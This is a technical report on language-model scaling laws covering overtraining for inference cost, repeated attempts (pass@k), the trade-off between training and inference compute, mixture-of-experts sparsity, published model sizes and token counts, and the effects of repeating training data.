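Developers pay for chips by the hour, and chips do much less useful work per hour in inference than in training. During inference, a model generates its output one token at a time, and the chip spends most of the time moving parameters out of memory. According to Sardana and colleagues, training typically uses 40 to 60 per cent of a chip's peak speed, while inference can use as little as 1 per cent.

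Low utilisation favours smaller models. Matching the quality of the 30-billion-parameter model over 5 trillion tokens of use takes the least total compute with 16.4 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. It costs the least with 8.6 billion parameters and 12.1 trillion training tokens, which cuts the bill from $10.8 million to $4.5 million. This calculation assumes 1 per cent utilisation for all generated text, which is pessimistic for a busy service that handles many requests at once. It also assumes that rounding the parameters to 8 bits does no harm. Under the refitted law, an 8.6-billion-parameter model would need well over 100 trillion training tokens to reach the required loss.

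Parameter count is only a rough guide to the cost of serving a model. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, found that one model can take up to 3.5 times as long to answer as another of the same size. A model has to compute its layers one after another, so a shallow, wide model is faster than a deep, narrow one. The researchers trained 63 small models, added the ratio of width to depth to the scaling law, and used the revised law to build a model with about a billion parameters that runs 1.8 times faster than comparable open models at similar accuracy.

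They also object that developers can't know D_inf before training, and *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) repeats the objection. Bian and colleagues prefer to minimise loss within set limits on model size, training data and response time. This avoids forecasting D_inf, but it leaves open how to choose the limits, and a sensible choice depends on expected use.

Falling prices make the forecast even harder. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) finds a median fall of 73-fold on a composite benchmark. If a cheaper model will replace today's within a year or two, a developer should count only the tokens that today's model will process before then, which lowers ρ and favours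 less overtraining.

### More attempts from a smaller model

Sardana and colleagues assume that a model answers each request once. A smaller model could also use its lower cost per token to try several times. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 2 per cent of the time succeeds 42 per cent of the time with 27 attempts.

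Roberts and colleagues build this into what they call train-to-test scaling laws. A developer has a training budget C_train and a separate inference budget C_inf for each token of an answer, and chooses N, D and k so that

6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf

Their measure of error is the average of −log pass@k over the questions in a task. They model it by adding a term to the Chinchilla law:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + H/k^δ

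Since k = C_inf/(2N), the new term grows with model size. At fixed training compute, the optimum is where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β + δH/k^δ

The last term is the value of the attempts a developer gives up by making the model larger. It moves the optimum towards fewer parameters and more training tokens.

Roberts and colleagues also fit accuracy directly. Because questions differ in difficulty, using only the average success rate would overestimate the benefit of repeated attempts, so they model the whole distribution of success rates across questions. Suppose a model solves one question 10 per cent of the time and another never. Its average success rate is 5 per cent, and at that rate at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 64 per cent of the time. The true figure is 44 per cent, the average of 88 per cent on the first question and zero on the second. The optimal model is even more overtrained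 under the accuracy version than under the loss version.

The data come from 106 models, 85 of which already existed and 21 of which are overtrained models that Roberts and colleagues added. The models have 5 to 901 million parameters and were trained on up to 120 billion tokens of web text. The eight tasks are four public benchmarks, such as predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and answering school science questions (ARC-Easy), and four synthetic sets that test recall, arithmetic, cause and effect, and spatial reasoning.

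They tested the laws by fitting them to the 85 existing models and predicting the results of the 21 new ones. The loss version was off by 2.8 per cent on average and the accuracy version by 8.4 per cent, and both were somewhat too optimistic. They then compared the best overtrained model with the best Chinchilla-style one at the same training compute, 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP, and the same inference budget. The overtrained model scored higher on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, the overtrained model, with 37 million parameters and about 3,100 training tokens per parameter, scored 49.9 per cent, while the Chinchilla-style model, with 455 million parameters and about 20 tokens per parameter, scored 27.3 per cent. The inference budget allowed 27 attempts for the smaller model and two for the larger.

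Even on such simple tasks, some scores are close to zero. On ARC-Easy, the overtrained model scored 0.14 per cent and the other model scored 0.07 per cent. Roberts and colleagues extend their curves to 10^25 FLOP, about 400,000 times the training compute of their largest runs.

Counting a question as solved if any attempt is correct also favours the small model. This measure suits programming when tests can reject wrong code, but 27 different diagnoses don't help a patient unless there is a way to pick the right one. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which an automatic scorer selects among the attempts. In that model, extra attempts are a better use of compute than extra training when the scorer is good and the task is easy, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

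### What replaces a tenfold cut in training compute

Roberts and colleagues keep the training and inference budgets separate. A developer who can move chips between the two also needs to know by what factor inference compute must rise to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. Published estimates of this factor range from about 10 to 100.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 estimates of how much extra inference makes up for less training. When a model can make repeated attempts and its answers are easy to check, a million times more inference makes up for a thousandfold cut in training, an average of 100-fold for each tenfold cut. When answers are hard to check, it takes about 28 times more inference to make up for a tenfold cut, and larger cuts can't be offset. Toby Ord's *How well does RL scale* (2025)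 uses 1,000-fold for a hundredfold cut, or about 32-fold for a tenfold one. Ord's earlier essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gave a range of 10 to 100. These figures are not independent, since Ord relies partly on Villalobos and Atkinson.

Ruiloba Portilla made a newer estimate from published scores of recent models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached 70 per cent with 111,300 inference tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the two token counts differ only 14-fold.

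Even 14-fold may overstate the extra compute, because models trained with less compute tend to be smaller and use fewer operations per token. If the weaker models had a third of the parameters, their inference compute would be only about five times higher. On the other hand, the comparison mixes models from different developers and dates, and a recent model in the lower group may score higher partly because of better methods or a stronger teacher model. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for any exact figure.

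Overtraining uses more training compute to reduce inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that it can cut inference compute at most fivefold, which requires 16 times more training compute. The refitted Chinchilla law gives a similar increase in training compute, about 14-fold.

Epoch AI uses the exchange rate to work out how a developer should divide its chips between training and inference. If a tenfold cut in training compute requires 10^a times more inference compute, then total compute is lowest when training takes a times as much compute as inference. The exponent a is 1.16 at a 14-fold exchange rate and 1.5 at a 32-fold rate, so inference would take between two thirds and nine tenths as much compute as training. Under the refitted law, those proportions correspond to four to six times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. The result assumes that a developer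 can still trade one kind of compute for the other. If it has already made its model as small as it can, heavy use may push inference compute far above training compute.

### Where the exchange fails

How much inference compute it takes to make up for less training compute varies with the task and the budget. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores level off beyond some number of inference tokens, and models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget. Whether OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b or gpt-oss-20b gains more from additional thinking depends on the task. The two models came out on the same day, and the larger one took nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from additional thinking as the smaller one did. On tau2-bench, which tests dialogue and tool use, the smaller model gained more. Each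 of these estimates is based on only two settings per model.

More attempts are also a poor substitute for one long attempt on some kinds of work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with very large token budgets. Splitting a fixed budget across parallel attempts helped most on self-contained questions and least on tasks such as software engineering, where a model works step by step in an environment that keeps its state. Most of Roberts and colleagues' tasks are self-contained, so the advantage they found for small models may not carry over to agents. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually score higher at large budgets, so a weaker model can't always catch up by using more tokens. Epoch AI thinks some tasks remain out of reach at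 any inference budget until a developer trains the model further.

Overtraining has similar limits. *Retrieval Capabilities of Large Language Models Scale with Pretraining FLOPs* (2025) compares a model with 125 million parameters, trained on about 10,000 tokens per parameter, with a model ten times larger, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. After fine-tuning, the two were equally good at finding relevant documents, though the small one took about six times as much compute to train. But on tasks a model has to learn from examples in its prompt, models with 3 billion parameters always beat the small one.

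Models can also use inference compute to search for information. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) tested models that could search text from standard training datasets while answering. On MMLU, this helped about as much as using five times the training compute. A small model with a good search tool may therefore do better on factual questions than you would expect from its loss.

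### Follower and leader

On a graph of loss against training compute, the 13.6-billion-parameter model in Sardana and colleagues' example lies above the frontier curve because it used 29 per cent more compute than its loss required. If the graph instead shows lifetime compute at 10 trillion tokens of use, the 30-billion-parameter model is the wasteful one. "Training compute" can also mean either the final run alone or all of development, including experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but its total development compute was probably larger.

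The effect of inference on the compute gap between a follower and a leader depends on how many users each has. Suppose the follower trains with 10^25 FLOP, the leader trains with 10^26, and each processes 130 trillion tokens for users. The leader's inference compute then equals its training compute, and its best ratio of training tokens to parameters is seven times the compute-optimal ratio. The follower's inference compute is 1.9 times its training compute, and its best ratio is 19 times the compute-optimal one. At these ratios, the leader's model reaches the same loss as a compute-optimal run with 72 per cent of the leader's training compute, while the equivalent figure for the follower is 48 per cent. The gap in equivalent compute therefore widens from ten to one to fifteen to one.

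If each developer instead uses as much compute for inference as for training, both overtrain by the same factor and the gap stays at ten to one. A follower with few users, whose inference takes a tenth of its training compute, should train close to the optimum. The gap between that follower and a leader that splits its compute equally then narrows to about seven to one.

A shortage of chips for serving users would strengthen the follower's case for overtraining, because an inference operation spent on one user is unavailable to another. If the follower values inference operations three times as highly as training operations, ρ in the formula becomes 3ρ. With equal compute for training and inference, the follower's best ratio then rises from 7 times the optimum to 49 times. Such a follower also can't easily make up for weaker training with longer answers. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI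 Governance* points out that a model that relies on more inference needs more compute per copy, so fewer copies can run. A follower with spare serving chips but too few for training should instead overtrain less and use more inference compute per answer.

The leader also has reasons to overtrain, since it probably has more users and a smaller model makes synthetic training data cheaper to generate. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* describes a developer that can double its output either by running twice as many copies of a model or by doubling the training compute. Doing both gives it four times the output for twice the total compute, so extra training is worth most to a developer that already runs many copies. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models across the industry have been shrinking relative to their Chinchilla-optimal size by about 42 per cent a year, which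 suggests that overtraining is not confined to developers short of chips.

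## What model sizes and token counts do developers choose?

Recent flagship models with published figures were trained on 15 to 40 tokens per parameter. But most of these models use only a small share of their parameters on any one token, so the range per active parameter is 39 to about 670. The same developers' small models are often trained on thousands of tokens per active parameter. Developers with less compute train their flagships on more tokens per active parameter, mainly because they use similar amounts of text to developers with much larger budgets but train models with fewer active parameters.

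### Published sizes and token counts

The figures below come mostly from Epoch AI's data on models released up to July 2025 and from three developers' own reports. The reports are *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Kimi K2 and K2-Horizon are unrelated. Ratios are in tokens per parameter, so a ratio of 400 is about 20 times an optimum of 20.

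| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
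| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 15 | 484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 673 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,460 |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B (2026) | 376 billion | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 40 | 640 |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B (2026) | 36.2 billion | 4.7 billion | 21.9 trillion | 606 | 4,700 |
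| K2-Horizon 32B (2026) | 32.2 billion | 32.2 billion | 21.9 trillion | 680 | 680 |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B (2026) | 3.8 billion | 3.8 billion | 21.9 trillion | 5,800 | 5,800 |

Meta used nearly the same amount of text for all three Llama models, so the ratio of tokens to parameters falls from 1,900 to 39 as the models get larger. The three models therefore lie on different loss-compute curves. The largest is fairly close to the frontier, while the smallest used more than twice the compute needed to reach its loss. How much Meta overtrains depends on the model.

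The K2-Horizon models show the same spread. Four of the six share a corpus of about 22 trillion tokens, but the flagship trained on only 15.1 trillion. Training the flagship took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, half as much as the dense 32B model, even though it has nearly 12 times as many parameters.

These ratios depend somewhat on which parameters and tokens are counted. The K2-Horizon figures leave out the matrices that turn tokens into numbers and back. With a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, those matrices add 1.3 billion parameters to the 3.7B model, and including them would lower its ratio from 5,800 to 4,300. The flagship's matrices hold 3.1 billion parameters, which is less than 1 per cent of its total but 13 per cent of its active parameters. Including them would lower its ratio from 640 to about 570 tokens per active parameter. The token counts also leave out mid-training, a later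 stage in which most of the K2-Horizon models processed another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text. Including those tokens, but not the matrices, would raise the flagship's ratio from 640 to about 720.

### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model replaces most of a dense model's feed-forward networks, which hold the bulk of its parameters, with many smaller networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, picks the few with the highest scores, and adds up their weighted outputs:

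output(x) = Σ p_i(x)·E_i(x)

Here x is the model's internal representation of the token, E_i is one of the chosen experts and p_i is its weight. K2-Horizon 36B-A4B has 100 of these experts in most layers and uses 8 of them for each token, plus one that processes every token. It also uses 4 out of 64 experts in part of its attention mechanism. In total, the model uses 4.7 billion of its 36.2 billion parameters for each token.

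Training compute depends on the number of active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, the 6ND rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total of 671 billion parameters would overstate compute 18-fold. Memory depends on the total, so the files for K2-Horizon 36B-A4B take up 75 gigabytes, slightly more than the 70 gigabytes for the dense 32B model.

Different tokens use different parameters, so the model as a whole can store more than a dense model with the same number of active parameters. This seems to matter most for factual knowledge. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, compares nine open-weight models (models anyone can download) and finds a correlation of 0.82 between score and total parameters. That is suggestive at best, because there are only nine models and they also differ in training. A version of DeepSeek's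 Flash model outscored three trillion-parameter models despite having about half as many parameters.

*DeepSeek-V4* provides a cleaner comparison because its two models, Flash and Pro, share an architecture and were trained on similar amounts of text. Flash does worse than Pro on knowledge tests, which the developers attribute to its smaller size. On reasoning tasks, Flash gets comparable results if it is allowed to generate more reasoning tokens.

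It is unclear whether to compare DeepSeek-V3's tokens per total parameter or its tokens per active parameter with the Chinchilla optimum. Its 22 tokens per total parameter would be close to optimal if loss depended only on total parameters, but the model would be overtrained about twentyfold if loss depended only on active ones.

### How much compute sparsity saves

A simple way to add sparsity to the Chinchilla law is to give each sparse model an effective size between its active and its total parameters. Let N_a be the active parameters, N_t the total, and s = N_t/N_a. Then

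N_eff = N_a·s^θ

L = E + A/(N_a·s^θ)^α + B/D^β

If θ is 0, the idle parameters are worthless. If θ is 1, they lower the loss as much as active ones do. Since the training compute is C = 6N_a·D, a dense model of the effective size, trained on the same text, would take

6·N_eff·D = C·s^θ

Sparsity therefore divides the compute needed for a given loss by s^θ and moves the whole frontier curve to the left by that factor. The best number of tokens per active parameter also rises by roughly the same factor, because each active parameter now comes with some inactive ones.

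Two of the K2-Horizon models give a rough value for θ. The sparse 36B-A4B and the dense 32B were trained on the same 21.9 trillion tokens, with the same batch size and number of steps. According to *K2-Horizon*, the sparse model's loss stayed close to the dense model's but modestly higher. The sparse model used a seventh of the dense model's compute and finished pre-training 1.2 to 3.7 points behind it on four benchmarks, including MMLU.

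Under the refitted Chinchilla law, a dense model with 4.7 billion parameters would have had a final loss about 0.10 nats higher than the 32B model's. If "modest" means 0.01 to 0.03 nats, the sparse model's effective size is 25 billion parameters at the smaller gap and 16 billion at the larger, and θ is about 0.8 or 0.6. A dense model trained on the same text to the same loss would take 5.3 or 3.4 times as much compute as the sparse model. Even with no gap, it would take 6.9 times as much, and θ would be 0.94.

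That is enough to roughly cancel the penalty for extreme overtraining. A dense model with 4.7 billion parameters, trained on 4,700 tokens per parameter, would have an equivalent compute on the dense frontier of about a tenth of what it used. The sparse model's equivalent compute is between 0.7 and 1.5 times what it used.

This comes from one pair of models, though, not a fitted law. The 36B-A4B design also included sparse attention and a new type of attention gate, and some of the saving may come from the gate. The calculation also uses coefficients from a much older recipe. Testing many values of s at several compute budgets would give much better evidence.

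Moonshot AI ran experiments of this kind before training Kimi K2. The technical blog post *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) reports that adding experts at fixed training compute consistently lowered the loss on held-out text. Moonshot therefore gave the model 384 experts per layer, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3, and kept the number active at eight. The result supports a θ above zero, but it doesn't imply that more experts are always worth having, because developers also have to pay for the memory that holds them.

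*Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and an overall scaling efficiency about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2. Sparsity changed little, from about 33 total parameters per active one in Kimi K2 to 27 in Kimi K3, so most of the gain probably came from other changes to the architecture, training and data.

Extending the estimate to DeepSeek-V3 is risky because its ratio of total to active parameters is 18, and the K2-Horizon pair tests only a ratio of 8. If θ is between 0.6 and 0.8, DeepSeek-V3 would match a dense model of 210 to 380 billion parameters trained on the same text, using between a sixth and a tenth of the compute. A follower that adopted such a design while the leader still trained dense models could make up most of a tenfold gap in chips, but only until the leader adopted it too.

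### Models with missing figures

You can tell a model's size from its downloadable weights, but not how much text it was trained on. For example, the European Open Source AI Index lists no information on Mistral Large 3's pretraining data. Mistral says that Large 3's successor, Mistral Large 4, has one trillion parameters. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that 49 billion of them are active and that training took roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips.

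Those numbers allow a rough estimate of the token count. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. If training ran at 20 to 40 per cent of that speed for two months, it would have used 1.0 to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for 35 to 70 trillion tokens. That is 720 to 1,440 tokens per active parameter and 35 to 70 per total parameter. The true figure would be lower if interruptions or training after the main run took up part of the two months, and could be higher if Mistral used lower precision.

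Kimi K3, whose size is also public, shows how quickly data needs grow with model size. If Moonshot had trained it on 33 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it would have 12 tokens per total parameter and about 320 per active parameter, both lower than Kimi K2's ratios. Matching Kimi K2's 484 tokens per active parameter would take 50 trillion tokens.

Outsiders usually have to estimate even the size of the leading closed models. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated it from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at about 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. A larger model is slower and more expensive to run on the same chips, so GPT-4o was probably much smaller than its predecessors.

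Erdil estimated GPT-4o's size using an internal Epoch AI cost model for running GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour. The estimate was that a model served comfortably above 100 tokens per second at OpenAI's prices would be about an eighth of GPT-4's size. Erdil puts GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters, so GPT-4o would have around 200 billion, though Erdil warns that this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic served at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million output tokens, may have had around 400 billion.

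A model's price and speed don't reveal how many tokens it was trained on. If OpenAI trained GPT-4o on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did with Llama 3, the ratio would be about 75 tokens per parameter, or between 38 and 150 within Erdil's margin of error. OpenAI may well have used more text, or trained the model partly on a larger model's outputs, which Erdil thinks is likely. The estimates are also for models from 2024. Erdil gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, so the estimates are no guide to the closed models of 2026.

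### Do followers overtrain more than leaders?

Among three flagship models, those trained with less compute used more tokens per active parameter. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, at 39 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek used about a twelfth of that compute for DeepSeek-V3, at 400 tokens per active parameter, and Moonshot used slightly less than DeepSeek for Kimi K2, at 484.

But all three developers used about 15 trillion tokens. Since N = C/(6D), the ratio for a given amount of text is

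D/N = 6D²/C

If the number of training tokens (D) is fixed, a tenth of the compute means ten times as many tokens per active parameter. For 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 36 tokens per active parameter at Llama 3.1 405B's compute and about 410 at DeepSeek-V3's, close to the real figures. With a tenth of the compute, a developer on the frontier curve would cut both text and parameters to about a third. DeepSeek and Moonshot instead used about as much text as Meta, with far fewer active parameters.

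The difference shrinks if idle parameters are given some weight. With θ between 0.6 and 0.8, DeepSeek-V3 has roughly 40 to 70 tokens per effective parameter, Kimi K2 has 30 to 60, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 40 to 80 and the K2-Horizon flagship has 70 to 120. Llama 3.1 405B has 39. By this measure, the followers' flagships range from slightly less overtrained than Meta's to about three times as overtrained, and overtraining takes fairly little extra compute at ratios this close to the optimum.

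Dense flagship models have no idle parameters to complicate the count, and their ratios of tokens to parameters show no clear pattern. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B was trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 26 tokens per parameter, while Mistral Large 2 was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and an estimated 235 tokens per parameter. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B used less compute, 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and 248 tokens per parameter. The large difference between Nvidia's and Mistral's ratios at similar compute suggests that a small budget is not the main reason for overtraining.

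Changes over time also count against a simple link between scarce chips and overtraining. DeepSeek roughly tripled its training compute between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, yet tokens per active parameter rose from 400 to 673. Tokens per total parameter stayed at about 21 because total parameters and training tokens both grew a little more than twofold. Meta increased training tokens from 2 trillion for Llama 2 70B to 15 trillion for Llama 3 70B without making the model larger, which raised tokens per parameter from 29 to 214. Erdil attributes that kind of choice largely to the surge in demand after ChatGPT, which made small models more valuable to run.

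This evidence doesn't show how the current leaders behave. DeepSeek's developers put their model three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning, and *Kimi K3* ranks below Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, so both companies are followers by performance. A proper test would need token counts for the leading models. The rough estimate for GPT-4o, 75 tokens per parameter against DeepSeek-V3's 22 per total parameter, suggests that the leader overtrains more, but it relies on a guessed token count and doesn't compare tokens per active parameter.

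Small models are poor evidence about chip shortages, because leaders and followers alike overtrain them heavily. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 1,900 tokens per parameter in the same year that it trained the 405-billion-parameter model. Two years later, the K2-Horizon 7B model had about 3,200, but the difference may reflect the date as well as the developers' budgets, since Meta's own ratio for models of this size had already risen from 286 with Llama 2 7B. Developers often choose a small model's size to fit a device. For example, the K2-Horizon 0.9B model is meant for phones, and its developers trained it on 5 trillion tokens, or about 5,700 per parameter.

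## What happens to the curve when text has to be repeated?

When a developer runs out of new text and repeats what it has, its model has a higher loss than the frontier curve predicts for the same compute. The gap is very small after two epochs and small but measurable after four. With more repetition, extra training eventually makes the model worse. How soon that happens depends mainly on how much compute the developer has relative to its unique text. If two developers have the same text, the one with more compute reaches that point first.

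### The supply of text

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text too poor to train on and includes a factor of two to five for repetition, so the stock of distinct text is roughly 60 to 150 trillion tokens. A compute-optimal run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 500 times the leader's budget in the running example, would need the whole 300 trillion.

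Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if they overtrained heavily. Training at a hundred times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters would have exhausted it in 2025. No model with published figures has come close to using all of it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the estimated stock.

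But the compute used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. On the frontier curve, training tokens grow roughly as the square root of compute, so demand for them doubles about once a year. A developer that needs 16 trillion tokens today would need 300 trillion in about four years.

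Good text runs out sooner. *InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance study, collected 15 trillion English tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and had 3.7 trillion left after removing near-duplicates across the whole archive. Other developers may remove duplicates less strictly, but then much of the text they keep is repeated. New web pages are also a less reliable source of human writing than they were. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026.

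### Repeated tokens at a discount

Most work on repetition starts from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters, some of them for hundreds of epochs. Let R now be the number of epochs, rather than the reducible loss, so that D = RU. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the Chinchilla law but replaced D with an effective number of tokens:

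D' = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))

When text is repeated, each epoch adds a fixed fraction less than the one before. The constant R* sets how quickly the value fades, and "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" estimates it at about 15. At that value, four epochs are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 epochs are worth as much as one pass over 10.5 times as much. No amount of repetition is worth more than 16 times the original text.

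The best-known result is that training on the same text for up to four epochs makes little difference to loss. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion. But the refitted Chinchilla law predicts a loss of about 2.15 nats for such a model, so the increase is about 0.011 nats, which is equivalent to losing about a sixth of the compute.

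A more basic problem is that the formula can't predict a rise in loss. D' can only increase with more epochs, so the predicted loss levels off. In practice, loss rises when a model sees the same text too often, because the model overfits, memorising that text at the expense of patterns that would help with new text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in their own runs but left it out of the formula because they expected suitable regularisation (training methods that discourage memorising) to prevent it.

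### A penalty for overfitting

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the damage directly. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-epoch runs and used it to predict the others as if every token were fresh. The actual losses were higher than predicted, and the difference grew with the number of epochs and the size of the model and shrank with the amount of unique text. Their simplest formula for this is

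L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P·(R − 1)·N/U

The data term counts repeated tokens in full, and the last term adds a separate penalty for overfitting. With its one extra coefficient, P, at 0.023 nats, this formula explains 95 per cent of the variance in the multi-epoch losses, compared with 58 per cent for the effective-data formula. A version with four extra coefficients explains 99 per cent, and its overfitting penalty grows roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of extra epochs.

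Since D = RU and C = 6ND, the quantity that P multiplies can also be written as

(R − 1)·N/U = C/(6U²) − N/U

The first term depends only on compute and unique text. Multiplying compute by ten makes it ten times larger, and doubling the unique text cuts it to a quarter. The developer can reduce the second term by training a larger model, which makes fewer passes over the text for a given compute budget and so has a smaller penalty.

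Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the models that three different laws predicted to be best for the same compute and the same 500 million unique tokens. The table gives perplexities, where lower is better:

| Law used to choose the model | 10^19 FLOP | 2 × 10^19 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, all tokens counted as fresh | 18.95 (390 million parameters, 8 epochs) | 20.44 (700 million, 10 epochs) |
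| Effective data and parameters | 18.65 (550 million, 6 epochs) | 19.34 (950 million, 7 epochs) |
| Overfitting penalty, four coefficients | 18.48 (700 million, 5 epochs) | 17.73 (2.2 billion, 3 epochs) |

At the larger budget, the best and worst choices differ by 0.14 nats. A developer using either of the older laws would have doubled its compute and got a worse model. Noise is unlikely to explain this, since Lovelace and colleagues report the 700-million-parameter, five-epoch model twice, at 18.48 and 18.52.

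Even with the best split, adding compute eventually stopped lowering perplexity. At 3 × 10^19 FLOP, Lovelace and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter model for two epochs on 500 million unique tokens, and its perplexity was 18.16, worse than the 17.73 reached with less compute. With 250 million unique tokens, perplexity fell from 23.4 to 22.9 and then rose to 23.1 as compute roughly tripled. Part of the rise may come from the learning rate, which was the same for all model sizes and may not have suited the largest models.

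The form of the penalty seems more reliable than its size, which is set by P. The same form also fits Muennighoff and colleagues' runs better than their own formula does, but the fitted P for those runs is only 0.003, an eighth of the other fitted value. P also depends on the training recipe. Much stronger weight decay, a common form of regularisation, cuts it by about 70 per cent.

### The value and cost of a repeated token

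Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, made two comparisons that earlier work had often mixed together. The cost of repetition is the extra loss compared with a model of the same size trained on the same number of fresh tokens. The value of repetition is what a developer gains by continuing to train on the text it has. If a repeated run reaches the loss that one epoch on U_eq fresh tokens would give, the value of each repeated token is

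η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

A value of 1 means that repeated tokens were as good as fresh ones, and 0 means that they were worthless.

They trained five model sizes, from 23 to 361 million parameters, at 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter and for 1 to 16 epochs. Across this grid, the cost in bits per byte follows

ΔL = 0.0203·z^1.07, where z = (R − 1)·N/U

Here N includes the embedding table. Bits per byte and nats per token measure the same prediction error, but the first is in bits and averaged over bytes of text instead of tokens. With four bytes per token, 0.01 bits per byte is about 0.028 nats per token.

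This z is the same quantity that appears in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty, and the exponent is close to one. This agreement is good evidence for the form, because the two groups used different text, optimisers and model designs. The penalty is more than twice as large as with Lovelace and colleagues' P. The optimiser may account for some of the difference. In a side test with a 59-million-parameter model, the penalty for four epochs was 0.011 bits per byte with Muon, Chai and Xiong's usual optimiser, and 0.005 with the more common AdamW, which Lovelace and colleagues used.

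A token in the second epoch is worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The value then falls, and repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, after about

R_c = 2.7·(D/N)^0.24

epochs. That is 5.5 epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300, with almost no effect of model size. Since this is an average over all repeats, the last epoch is worth less than half.

Chai and Xiong also confirmed that a discount on repeated tokens can't describe heavy repetition. If η lies between 0 and 1, the discount implies that a repeated run never does worse than a single epoch on the same text. Of the 80 repeated runs they could compare directly with a single epoch, 21 did worse.

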